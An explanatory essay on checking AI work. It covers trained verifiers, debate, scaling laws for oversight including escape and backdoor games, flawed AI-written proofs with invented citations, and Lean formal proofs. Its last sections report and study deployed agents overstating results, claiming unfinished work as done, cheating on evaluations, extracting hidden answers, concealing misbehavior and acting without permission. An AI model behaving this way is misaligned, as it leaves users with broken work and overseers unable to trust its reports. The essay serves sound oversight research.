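Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, rely on the fact that errors are easier to find with a correct solution at hand. They show a model a reference solution and a flawed attempt and ask it to criticize the attempt, then train a copy of the model to give the same criticism without the reference. When the trained checker rejects a solution, the model that wrote it tries again using the feedback, for up to 20 rounds.

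With an untrained checker, the scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated, as one would expect if the revisions were becoming more convincing but no better. The trained checker roughly doubled final accuracy on new math problems. On hard ones, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 27.4%, compared with 17.8% for an unaided model four times its size. On the hardest science questions, accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0%.

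This is some evidence that checking skills carry over from solved problems to new ones, though the new problems were of the same kind and difficulty. The method depends on the reference solution being correct and on the model finding the real flaw by comparing that solution with the one being checked. Part of the training also grades solutions only by their final answers.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked experts to score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a verifier to list each proof's faults and predict the experts' score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts'. It could therefore get the full reward for correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if it had invented the faults it listed.

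To prevent this, the researchers used expert ratings of the verifier's reports to train a second checker, which assesses whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is multiplied by this checker's rating. The reports' average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, these ratings came from the second checker, so they partly measure how well the verifier learned to write reports that this checker rates highly.

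In the last two rounds of training, the pair of checkers entirely replaced the experts in labeling proofs. For each new proof, the verifier writes many reports, and the second checker examines any that mention faults. If the second checker confirms enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no fault in any report, the proof counts as correct. The researchers say that in spot checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

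At the last step, the method assumes that any flaw would have been found. Repetition makes this reasonable for ordinary mistakes. If each report has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 reports all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier can't detect some kind of flaw, more reports won't help. The second checker won't help either, because in the labeling procedure it reviews only the faults that the verifier reports, to reject any that are invented.

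Wu and Raghunathan tried a second checker in their own system and saw little benefit. They used GPT-5.2 because they did not have DeepSeek's second checker, so their result is weak evidence against DeepSeek's.

Debate can work without an answer key, because developers can reward each debater for persuading the judge. The title of a 2024 paper by Akbir Khan and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, expresses the hope behind this approach. If the truth is easier to defend, better debaters should make the judge more accurate. Zhou cites another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in which weak judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Debate ultimately relies on the judge's verdict, so it works only if false arguments, including obfuscated ones, lose more often than true ones.

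### How oversight changes with the capability gap

All these methods become harder to rely on as the system being checked pulls ahead of its checker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who checks, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the check. Each has an Elo rating, the system that chess uses to rank players, and the Guard's chance of winning is

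p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where H and G are the two ratings in that game. A Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues assume that as a model's general ability increases, its skill at a particular game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly reflect how appealing users find a model's answers.

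Models of different abilities played four games. In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a malicious function in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story. The fourth game was a debate in front of a judge.

The researchers also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. They can be compared by assuming that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability and that the target is 400 points above the first Guard. If equally able Guards and Houdinis are evenly matched, a single check succeeds 9% of the time, and two stages of 200 points each both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage, the figures are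 50% for a single check and 58% for two stages. Intermediate checkers therefore help only if the game favors the checker.

Using the best number of stages for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated the following success rates for a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

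Debate looks best, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by guessing. More encouragingly, stronger debaters were no better at misleading a given judge, and stronger judges were more accurate. In Backdoor Code, a stronger Houdini had a larger advantage, mainly because it more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Its working backdoors were no more likely than a weaker Houdini's to get past the reviewer.

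These estimates are extrapolated from simple games. The researchers told the models to deceive but did not train them to, so a Houdini trained against its Guard might do considerably better. Gupta and Joshi cite a newer study of ordinary checking, in which a checker without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, even though nobody had trained the strong models to fool it.

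Training a small checker can partly make up for its size. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, a trained checker with 1.7 billion parameters was as useful to an 8-billion-parameter model as that model's own untrained checking, and a trained checker with 4 billion did almost as well as one with 8 billion. Both small checkers were trained on problems with reference solutions.

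## Plausible but wrong proofs

A mathematical proof usually has no final answer to compare with a key. Instead, every step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results, and a single gap that nobody can repair leaves the theorem unproved. Experts can therefore often point to the exact line where a convincing argument fails. The systems in this section made their errors while attempting to solve the problems, unlike the sneaky provers, which researchers rewarded for writing wrong solutions.

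### Where convincing proofs fail

Much of the detail comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how four systems did on ten such problems and what the referees found wrong with each solution. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses built by university teams, programs that call publicly available models many times.

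Some of the failed proofs rest on a bad lemma, an intermediate result that the rest of the argument needs. One problem concerned how often a weighted sum of random zeros and ones reaches its average. The solution from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) harness relied on a lemma to which the referees found a counterexample. ChatGPT's lemma was so strong that even a slightly weaker version would settle a form of an open conjecture. Both solutions presented their lemmas as consequences of published work that does not appear to contain them.

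Other proofs skip the hard part. On a problem about matroids, which are structures that generalize the independence of vectors, ChatGPT explained the easy material clearly and at length. For the crucial step it gave only one vague paragraph, which relied on insufficient "standard arguments" and cited important but irrelevant works. On another problem, the Princeton harness split the proof into cases, solved an easy one, and then declared success based on an unjustified claim.

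A misquoted theorem can be harder to spot. In a problem about random processes, ChatGPT cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem, and ChatGPT had itself called this the key point. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

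A system can also change the problem. The Princeton harness had to prove that certain algebras have a property called proper proximality. It made up a definition of the property and supported it with a paper that predates the general definition, so its argument was irrelevant to the question.

ChatGPT's solution to a geometry problem is simple enough to show in outline. The mathematician Larry Guth had asked for a proof of a relation between the side lengths of two four-dimensional boxes, given a certain kind of map from one to the other. The solution runs as follows:

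1. Proposition 9.1 of Guth's earlier paper "Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles" establishes a theorem that is essentially equivalent to the required relation. **(The flaw: the paper contains no such statement.)**
2. The required relation follows from this theorem.

Step 2 is sound, so a reader who checks only whether the conclusion follows will find nothing wrong. All three referees caught the error, which they could do by opening Guth's paper. That takes less mathematical skill than finding a subtle mistake in a calculation, but a hurried reader may not think to do it.

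### Grading studies from 2025 and 2026

Early tests of mathematical ability mostly checked final answers. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff* had 11 leading models write full proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a demanding high-school competition, and found that they had substantial difficulty arguing rigorously. Models that did well in answer-only competitions could evidently still write flawed proofs.

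That finding was soon outdated. The same year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal-level results on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organization could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

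Researchers then moved to problems without published solutions. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten research questions in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. The organizers did not grade the attempts. OpenAI shared attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that they were hard to verify without expert review.

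Three larger trials show roughly how many such proofs survive that review. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports the results. First Proof graded its second batch in June 2026. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

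| Trial | Candidate proofs | Result of expert review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 212, from 700 problems | 63 correct, 13 of them for the intended problem | A team of mathematicians, then specialists |
| First Proof, second batch | 39, for 10 problems | 17 passed | 30 specialists, at least two per solution |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | 722, from about 4,000 problems | No complete review | Outside mathematicians, after the release |

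Aletheia includes a checker for proofs written in ordinary language, and the 212 candidates are the ones it marked as potentially correct. Experts could give a definite verdict on 200 and found 137 fundamentally flawed, so at least 64% of the 212 proofs that passed the automated check were wrong. This percentage is not the checker's false positive rate, because nobody graded the proofs it rejected.

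Eight of the 13 solutions to the intended problems already existed in the literature. The other five seemed new, though the team's experts did not think any of them would justify a research paper on its own. Feng and colleagues had at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they searched further. OpenAI had run into the same difficulty in October 2025, when one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found existing papers that the database's owner had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

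Mathematicians who mostly did not specialize in the relevant fields first narrowed the candidate solutions to 27, at the risk of some wrong verdicts. Specialists then examined those carefully. The longest step was not one Feng and colleagues had expected: finding out whether a solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended question.

In First Proof, a solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. Of the 22 failing solutions, three needed major work and 19 were rejected. At least one system produced a passing solution to seven of the ten problems. The Princeton harness produced only one passing solution, but its team reported that technical faults had corrupted the run. Excluding that run, 16 of 29 solutions (55%) passed. These systems used models that were public in May 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

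The solutions were much cheaper to generate than to grade. ChatGPT's ten solutions cost $117 in computing, or about $12 each. To grade the 39 solutions from all four systems, the organizers brought 30 specialists to Harvard for two days. If everyone attended both days, that is about a day and a half of expert time per solution. Repairing a proof can take even longer. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix a solution that had the right approach.

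More computation helped with some errors. Referees flagged a wrong, irrelevant or invented citation in seven of ChatGPT's ten solutions. A harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University relied mainly on the same model but cost 27 times as much to run. Referees flagged such citations in two of the harness's nine solutions. The harness passed on six problems, one more than ChatGPT alone.

Most of the outside review of OpenAI's release comes after publication, reversing the usual order. The company posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements.

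Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, citing Scientific American. Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, which gives a minimum number of flawed papers but not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

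Readers cannot follow some of the manuscripts at all, which is the opposite problem to a disguised error. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The article's author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and its reply described the result as "a serious hallucination". That reply is weak evidence against the proof, because automated checkers often reject valid work.

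### How the errors differ from human ones

Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medalist, says that flawed AI proofs often look perfect. Their errors are subtle, but they look stupid once someone spots them. "No human would have actually made that mistake," he says in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*. He thinks AI lacks the sense of smell that warns a mathematician when an argument has taken a wrong turn.

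The Princeton harness's attempt at Guth's problem contains an error of this kind. Its first page has two inequalities. In each, if both boxes grow by a factor of c, the left side grows by a factor of c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. A mathematician would normally check this before trying to prove such a formula. The relation Guth asked for passes the test, because both sides always grow at the same rate.

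Human mathematicians make mistakes too, but their writing often shows where they struggled. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls this "natural friction". An author who found a step difficult may state a lemma with unusual care, change notation or add an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. AI text has nearly flawless spelling and formatting, but often covers trivial points at length and the most interesting ones briefly. First Proof's referees also repeatedly reported that routine steps were meticulous while the hardest had little support.

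Even a correct proof is harder to check when every step looks equally easy, because the reader has no reason to spend more time on one step than another. Tao argues that an AI tool can polish a proof until it is easy to read but hard to learn from. Zhu and colleagues suspected a similar effect when preference training made all justifications more fluent and wrong ones harder to catch.

Specialists could find the decisive flaw in most of First Proof's rejected solutions. These proofs were therefore unlike obfuscated arguments, where even an expert who knows the conclusion is false cannot locate the error. Checking them required the right specialist and enough of that person's time, and both may be scarce. According to Tao, the Erdős database already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check them, and some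 of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to do so.

### What a formal proof guarantees

The strongest remedy is to write the proof in a form that a computer can check. Lean is a programming language designed for this. An author writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules.

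Checking proofs in Lean deals with most of the failures described above. An author has to prove any lemma they use, and a false lemma can't be proved unless the axioms contradict each other or the kernel has a bug. If the proof omits a case, Lean reports that part of the goal remains unproved. A theorem from Lean's library comes with its exact conditions, so nobody can cite an "almost everywhere" result as if it held everywhere. The check doesn't depend on how fluent the writing is or on who or what found the proof. The kernel is small enough for experts to audit, and they can also recheck proofs with independently written kernels.

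Formal proof used to be too laborious for most research, but AI has changed this quickly. In January 2026, Feng and colleagues objected that only a tiny share of the research literature existed in Lean, which limited what a model could build on. By September, mathematicians had heard of a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Baker's (2026) *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

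In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with a formal proof of each. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), by the technology company noze, discusses only how the results are guaranteed and does not claim to judge the results themselves. The two can be separated because someone who cannot follow the mathematics can still run the check on a formal proof.

The October release was less thorough. Only about 42% of its main results had a Lean formalization, according to Infobae. Even for those results, Lean's kernel checks the formal proof and not the English manuscript, so a reader of the manuscript could still pick up a mistake that isn't in the formal proof.

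### What still needs a human reader

A formal proof can also hide a gap behind an assumption. Lean lets authors declare new axioms or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. ChatGPT could have declared its invented Proposition 9.1 as an axiom, and the kernel would have accepted the deduction from it. This is easy to detect if someone checks, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those that stand in for missing proofs. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any others on the list deserve attention.

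It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. Someone might write a − b = 0 in Lean to state that two whole numbers a and b are equal. But Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so by convention 2 − 5 equals 0, and the formula means only that a is no greater than b. A model could prove this weaker statement correctly, and a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction would believe it had proved equality. An author can also give a theorem conditions that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but empty.

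Some questions have no single obvious translation into Lean. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. When Epoch AI, a research organization, included the problem in a set of Lean statements of open Erdős problems, it had to write three conjectures, one for each answer still possible.

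In the Aletheia trial, 50 of the 63 correct solutions answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not meant, and many of these readings made the problem trivial. Feng and colleagues had not told Aletheia which conventions the database uses, so it often confused legitimate meanings of a technical term, such as two operations that mathematicians both call convolution. In other cases, the database or Erdős himself had omitted a condition from the problem statement.

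Problem 75 is the most instructive case. Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem, which the database had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed. A faithful translation into Lean would have reproduced the flaw, and the kernel would have certified a proof of the wrong theorem. These mismatches arose in ordinary language, but they carry over into formal statements. Feng and colleagues warn that many statements in the database are flawed if taken literally.

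They conclude that formal verification cannot help with misread problems or with finding earlier solutions. On a Lean community forum (2026), Joseph Myers replied that it could still help separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 correct ones, but could not show whether a result was interesting. Both points seem right. Lean would have saved the reviewers most of the search for errors, but they would still have had to do the part of the review that took longest.

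Checking a theorem's statement is usually much less work than checking its proof, since a statement that fits on one page may have a proof of several hundred pages. The difference is smaller if the statement relies on many new definitions, because a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. A model that writes both the definitions and the proof can also easily make a hard theorem provable by getting a definition wrong, deliberately or not.

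### Imitation or optimization?

Tao writes that generative AI "optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output". This is a general description, not an experimental result, and First Proof's failures may have a simpler explanation. Language models learn from published mathematics, where authors often write that a claim follows from standard arguments and cite a paper for the details. A model that cannot complete a hard step may write the sort of sentence that usually appears at that point in a published proof. The result would look like a real proof even if training never rewarded the model for persuading a checker.

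Optimization could produce the same text if developers train a model on a grader's verdicts, as DeepSeek did with its proof-writing model. If the grader checks routine algebra carefully but accepts citations without checking them, training will favor proofs that cite a result where the argument has a gap. The sneaky provers' errors also became fewer and more concentrated over time. This resemblance hints at optimization, but a mathematician who is stuck will also have a gap at the hardest step.

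Part of ChatGPT's false confidence may also come from its prompt. First Proof ran ChatGPT with a prompt from OpenAI that told it not to return until it had a complete proof. It failed on five problems, and the editors' summaries do not mention an admitted gap in any of those solutions. The UCLA and ETH–Aarhus harnesses relied mainly on the same model, but each acknowledged a gap in one of its failed solutions. A simple test would be to run the same problems with a prompt that welcomes partial results.

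Researchers could separate imitation from optimization by training two copies of one model, rewarding one when an AI grader accepts its written proofs and the other when the Lean kernel accepts its formal ones. Because the kernel does not respond to style, training would not reward the second copy for hiding a gap in its prose. Both copies would then write ordinary proofs of new theorems, and referees who did not know which copy had written a proof would record how long they took to find the flaw. The comparison should include only theorems that both copies got wrong, since otherwise one copy's flawed proofs might be of harder theorems. If the grader-trained copy's flaws took longer to find, this would be evidence of optimization for appearance, while similar times would favor imitation.

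Another test would be to have the proofs checked by a different grader that is equally accurate but was not used in training. Proofs that exploit the training grader's particular weaknesses should fool it more often than they fool the other grader, while proofs that merely imitate published mathematics should fool both about equally.

A model's reasoning might show whether it had detected a gap in its proof. First Proof published the systems' logs, so researchers could look for signs that ChatGPT had searched for Proposition 9.1 without finding it. Detecting the gap would point to concealment, but even if the model had not detected it, training could still have optimized its proofs to look checkable, because training can favor a habit that the model never describes.

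Selection can also happen after training. Aletheia's checker chose 212 candidates from the answers to 700 problems. This selects for proofs that look right to that checker, whatever the underlying model had learned. To measure the effect on human reviewers, experts could time how long they take to find the errors in a sample of the flawed proofs that the checker rejected, and compare that with the time they needed for the 137 flawed proofs that it let through.

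## How deployed AI agents report their own work

Someone who gives an AI agent a day's work, such as reorganizing a large program, usually starts by reading the agent's own account of what it did and may never check the work itself. An error in that account can make unfinished work look finished.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI agents routinely oversold their results, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly had not. He had mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long and difficult jobs with little supervision. The behavior occurred mostly on large tasks that a program could not easily check. He expects much less of it in ordinary programming that a person follows closely.

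In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something, and to make the program interruptible at certain points. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no interruption points and did no testing. The existing tests passed, but only because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

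Another agent ran a script to set up new machines and saw error messages, but reported that the task was done. A third built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away an intermediate answer. It showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the problem, then identified it as soon as he asked if there were any issues. He also made agents declare that they had completed a checklist before they could stop, and sometimes the declaration was false. Even so, he says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way.

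Other users described similar behavior in the forum discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. One wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then dismissed the failing test as a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether this was true. Another quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to write a paper. Schwartz asked for a plot with an uncertainty band based on three sources of error. Claude dropped one source because it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve to look smoother. By then, Claude had stopped finding mistakes when asked to look for them, so asking directly does not always reveal them.

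Greenblatt found that a second agent, told to review the work critically and ignore existing descriptions of it, usually gave a reasonable picture in simple cases. On harder projects, the first agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer, occasionally even when he told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Reviewers' ratings could correlate poorly with real progress, partly because agents that cheated accomplished less but their work looked better. He estimates that prompts and reviews tailored to his own projects resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

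### Why leaving something out can pay

Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects that its main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks where the grader has trouble telling good work from work that only looks good. Work that only looks good usually takes less effort to produce.

An agent can earn a higher reward by silently omitting work than by attempting it, even when the grader would prefer complete work. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if the grader approves the job and 0 otherwise, and one part of the job is difficult. If the agent attempts that part, it succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails visibly. If it silently leaves the part out, the grader notices 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.6 for attempting the part, 0.7 for silently omitting it, and 0 for admitting the omission. In general, silent omission earns more whenever the grader's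 chance of missing the gap is higher than the agent's chance of doing the work properly.

This fits Greenblatt's observations. The parts that agents skipped were typically ones they were likely to get wrong and that a program could not easily check. But he inferred the incentives from the agents' behavior and calls his account speculative. He thinks the models act mostly from habits that training instilled, aided by motivated reasoning, rather than from a plan to deceive. One commenter thought this was too generous, since everything Greenblatt described would also be consistent with models trying as hard as they can to do what training would have rewarded.

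### Well-behaved models or incapable ones?

The most detailed reply to Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* came from an employee of an AI company who had sometimes called current models "pretty aligned". The employee accepted Greenblatt's observations and came away thinking the models were more misaligned than they had previously believed. But the employee saw no sign that the models were secretly working against their developers or pursuing goals of their own, which many researchers had feared a few years ago from models this capable. In the employee's view, careless habits that mislead users are easier to detect and less dangerous than a deliberate strategy.

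Greenblatt agreed with much of this but thought the good news was modest, because he had never considered such scheming likely at this level of ability, putting the chance at about 2%. But he had been surprised that companies released models that cheated so often, since he had expected the cheating to be easy to train away.

Part of the disagreement was about whether models try to cover up their mistakes. The employee thought they generally admit them when asked. Another commenter pointed to a case in Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.7 that involved a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had never started a subtask, but when the user asked why the subtask was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking on the work would cause delay. The employee replied that such behavior came from early versions of the model and was probably gone by the final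 one. Anthropic wrote only that the examples came "from varying snapshots", which doesn't establish whether the final version still behaved this way.

Other readers attributed the behavior that Greenblatt called misalignment to a lack of ability. A model that cannot tell whether a refactored program works will report success without intending to deceive. Greenblatt concedes that this could partly explain many of his examples. One commenter worried more about such innocent errors than about careless effort, because a model that believes its bad solution is correct gives no sign that anything is wrong. Another noted that people in large organizations also hide mistakes and exaggerate their successes, probably for similar reasons, and thought the problem might be easier to fix in AI systems.

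### How METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol

Greenblatt did not count how many of his agents' reports were accurate, so his account gives no error rate. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, encountered a related problem under controlled conditions while trying to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

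METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

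| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. An evaluator who checked only whether the final answers passed would have got an estimate more than 20 times as high as the one from METR's usual method.

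These figures measure cheating, which a model may openly admit. METR also observed "concealing misbehavior", both in its own tests and in incidents that OpenAI shared with it, but gives no rate. It cautions that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

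### What developers report

AI companies describe their own tests in system cards, which accompany new models. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges instances of cheating and fabrication in its card for GPT-5.6. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes a test on coding problems that have no legitimate solution. According to *Section 4a*, an online copy of the card's alignment assessment, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. When the prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

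Cheating is falling on this measure. Greenblatt, who cites the 20% figure, calls it similar to earlier models' rates, which is hard to reconcile with the 37.5% for Opus 4.6. He argues more convincingly that falling rates in system cards may reflect easier tasks rather than better conduct, because models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and a fixed set of tasks becomes easier as models improve. This concern applies less to impossible problems, which no model can solve honestly. But the rates don't measure whether the models told the user what they had done.

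The same card rated Mythos Preview at least as highly as Opus 4.6 on six aspects of its conduct as a coding agent, and gave it a top score of 10 for honesty in one condition. Greenblatt is wary of such scores because the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also led him to expect better behavior than he saw. His unusual way of using the models may explain part of the gap.

The clearest report of a model getting worse at describing its work concerns OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor':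 OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety said that it did worse on two safety evaluations, but the original report didn't identify them. The public therefore doesn't know how much worse the model was, or what OpenAI counted as an inaccurate account.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. An agent that finishes more of its tasks has fewer occasions to claim falsely that it has finished, but it can still misdescribe how it did the work. Similarly, Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, mainly, he thinks, because it could work with more text at once. It also cheated much more, although he had begun giving it tasks that made cheating more likely.

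### Accurate records and poor judgment

An agent can produce unconvincing research without hiding anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the two agent-written papers with no hidden experiments came from "shadow evaluations". The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and a separate computing budget. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

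The agents did all the engineering without human help, including repairing faulty rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers who had already answered the same questions rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were not neutral judges, because they had taken their own approach and knew that an AI had written the papers, but the faults they found were serious. One agent tested six statistics it had designed, found that none worked, and concluded that a model's internal activity held no useful signal for the task. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the corresponding human paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

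The agent's own AI reviewer had raised the same objection. These internal reviewers never recommended acceptance during the project, and the agents admitted in their completion reports that the latest verdict was a weak reject. But both agents gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer and cited its favorable verdict in their final reports. They mostly responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The other expert, David Africa, found the resulting paper so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. The caveats were presumably honest, but they made the paper harder to check.

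A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all of the same failures, but two research questions are too few to compare models or show a trend.

### Why field reports cannot settle the cause

The agent that ignored the setup script's errors could have written "done" for several reasons. Graders may have rewarded it in training for reports that mention no failures. It may have imitated the many status messages in its training data that announce success after similar commands. Or it may not have recognized that the errors mattered.

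Agents often admit a problem as soon as someone asks, which Greenblatt takes as a sign of misalignment. Such an admission shows that the model can recognize the problem when it looks again, but not that it had recognized it when it wrote the report. The question may also hint that there is a problem to find. Greenblatt mentions that a request to look for issues once led a model to ask repeatedly which issue he meant, when there was none. A fairer test would put the same question to agents after both finished and unfinished tasks and count both true and false admissions.

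Imitation can also occur within a single project. Greenblatt thinks models tend to go along with earlier outputs, so one misleading write-up can make the next agent's report misleading too. The second report would then be weak evidence of how training had rewarded that agent.

Changes in the recorded rate of false reports between model generations are just as ambiguous. If 10% of a model's reports are false and testers catch 80% of those, they will record a rate of 8%. They will record 4% for a successor that misreports half as often, but also for one that misreports just as often if they catch only 40% of its false reports. METR considers it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was fairly overt, and says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model misbehaves less or is just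 caught less often requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can show, and the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Experiments can show that training is a possible cause. One commenter on Greenblatt's post built a word game in which a model must link words that appear together in common phrases. The model learned to raise its reward by insisting that its phrases were very common, even when they weren't. But the game was designed to be exploitable, and Greenblatt is unsure how much of the behavior would remain if developers fixed the incentives in their current training tasks.

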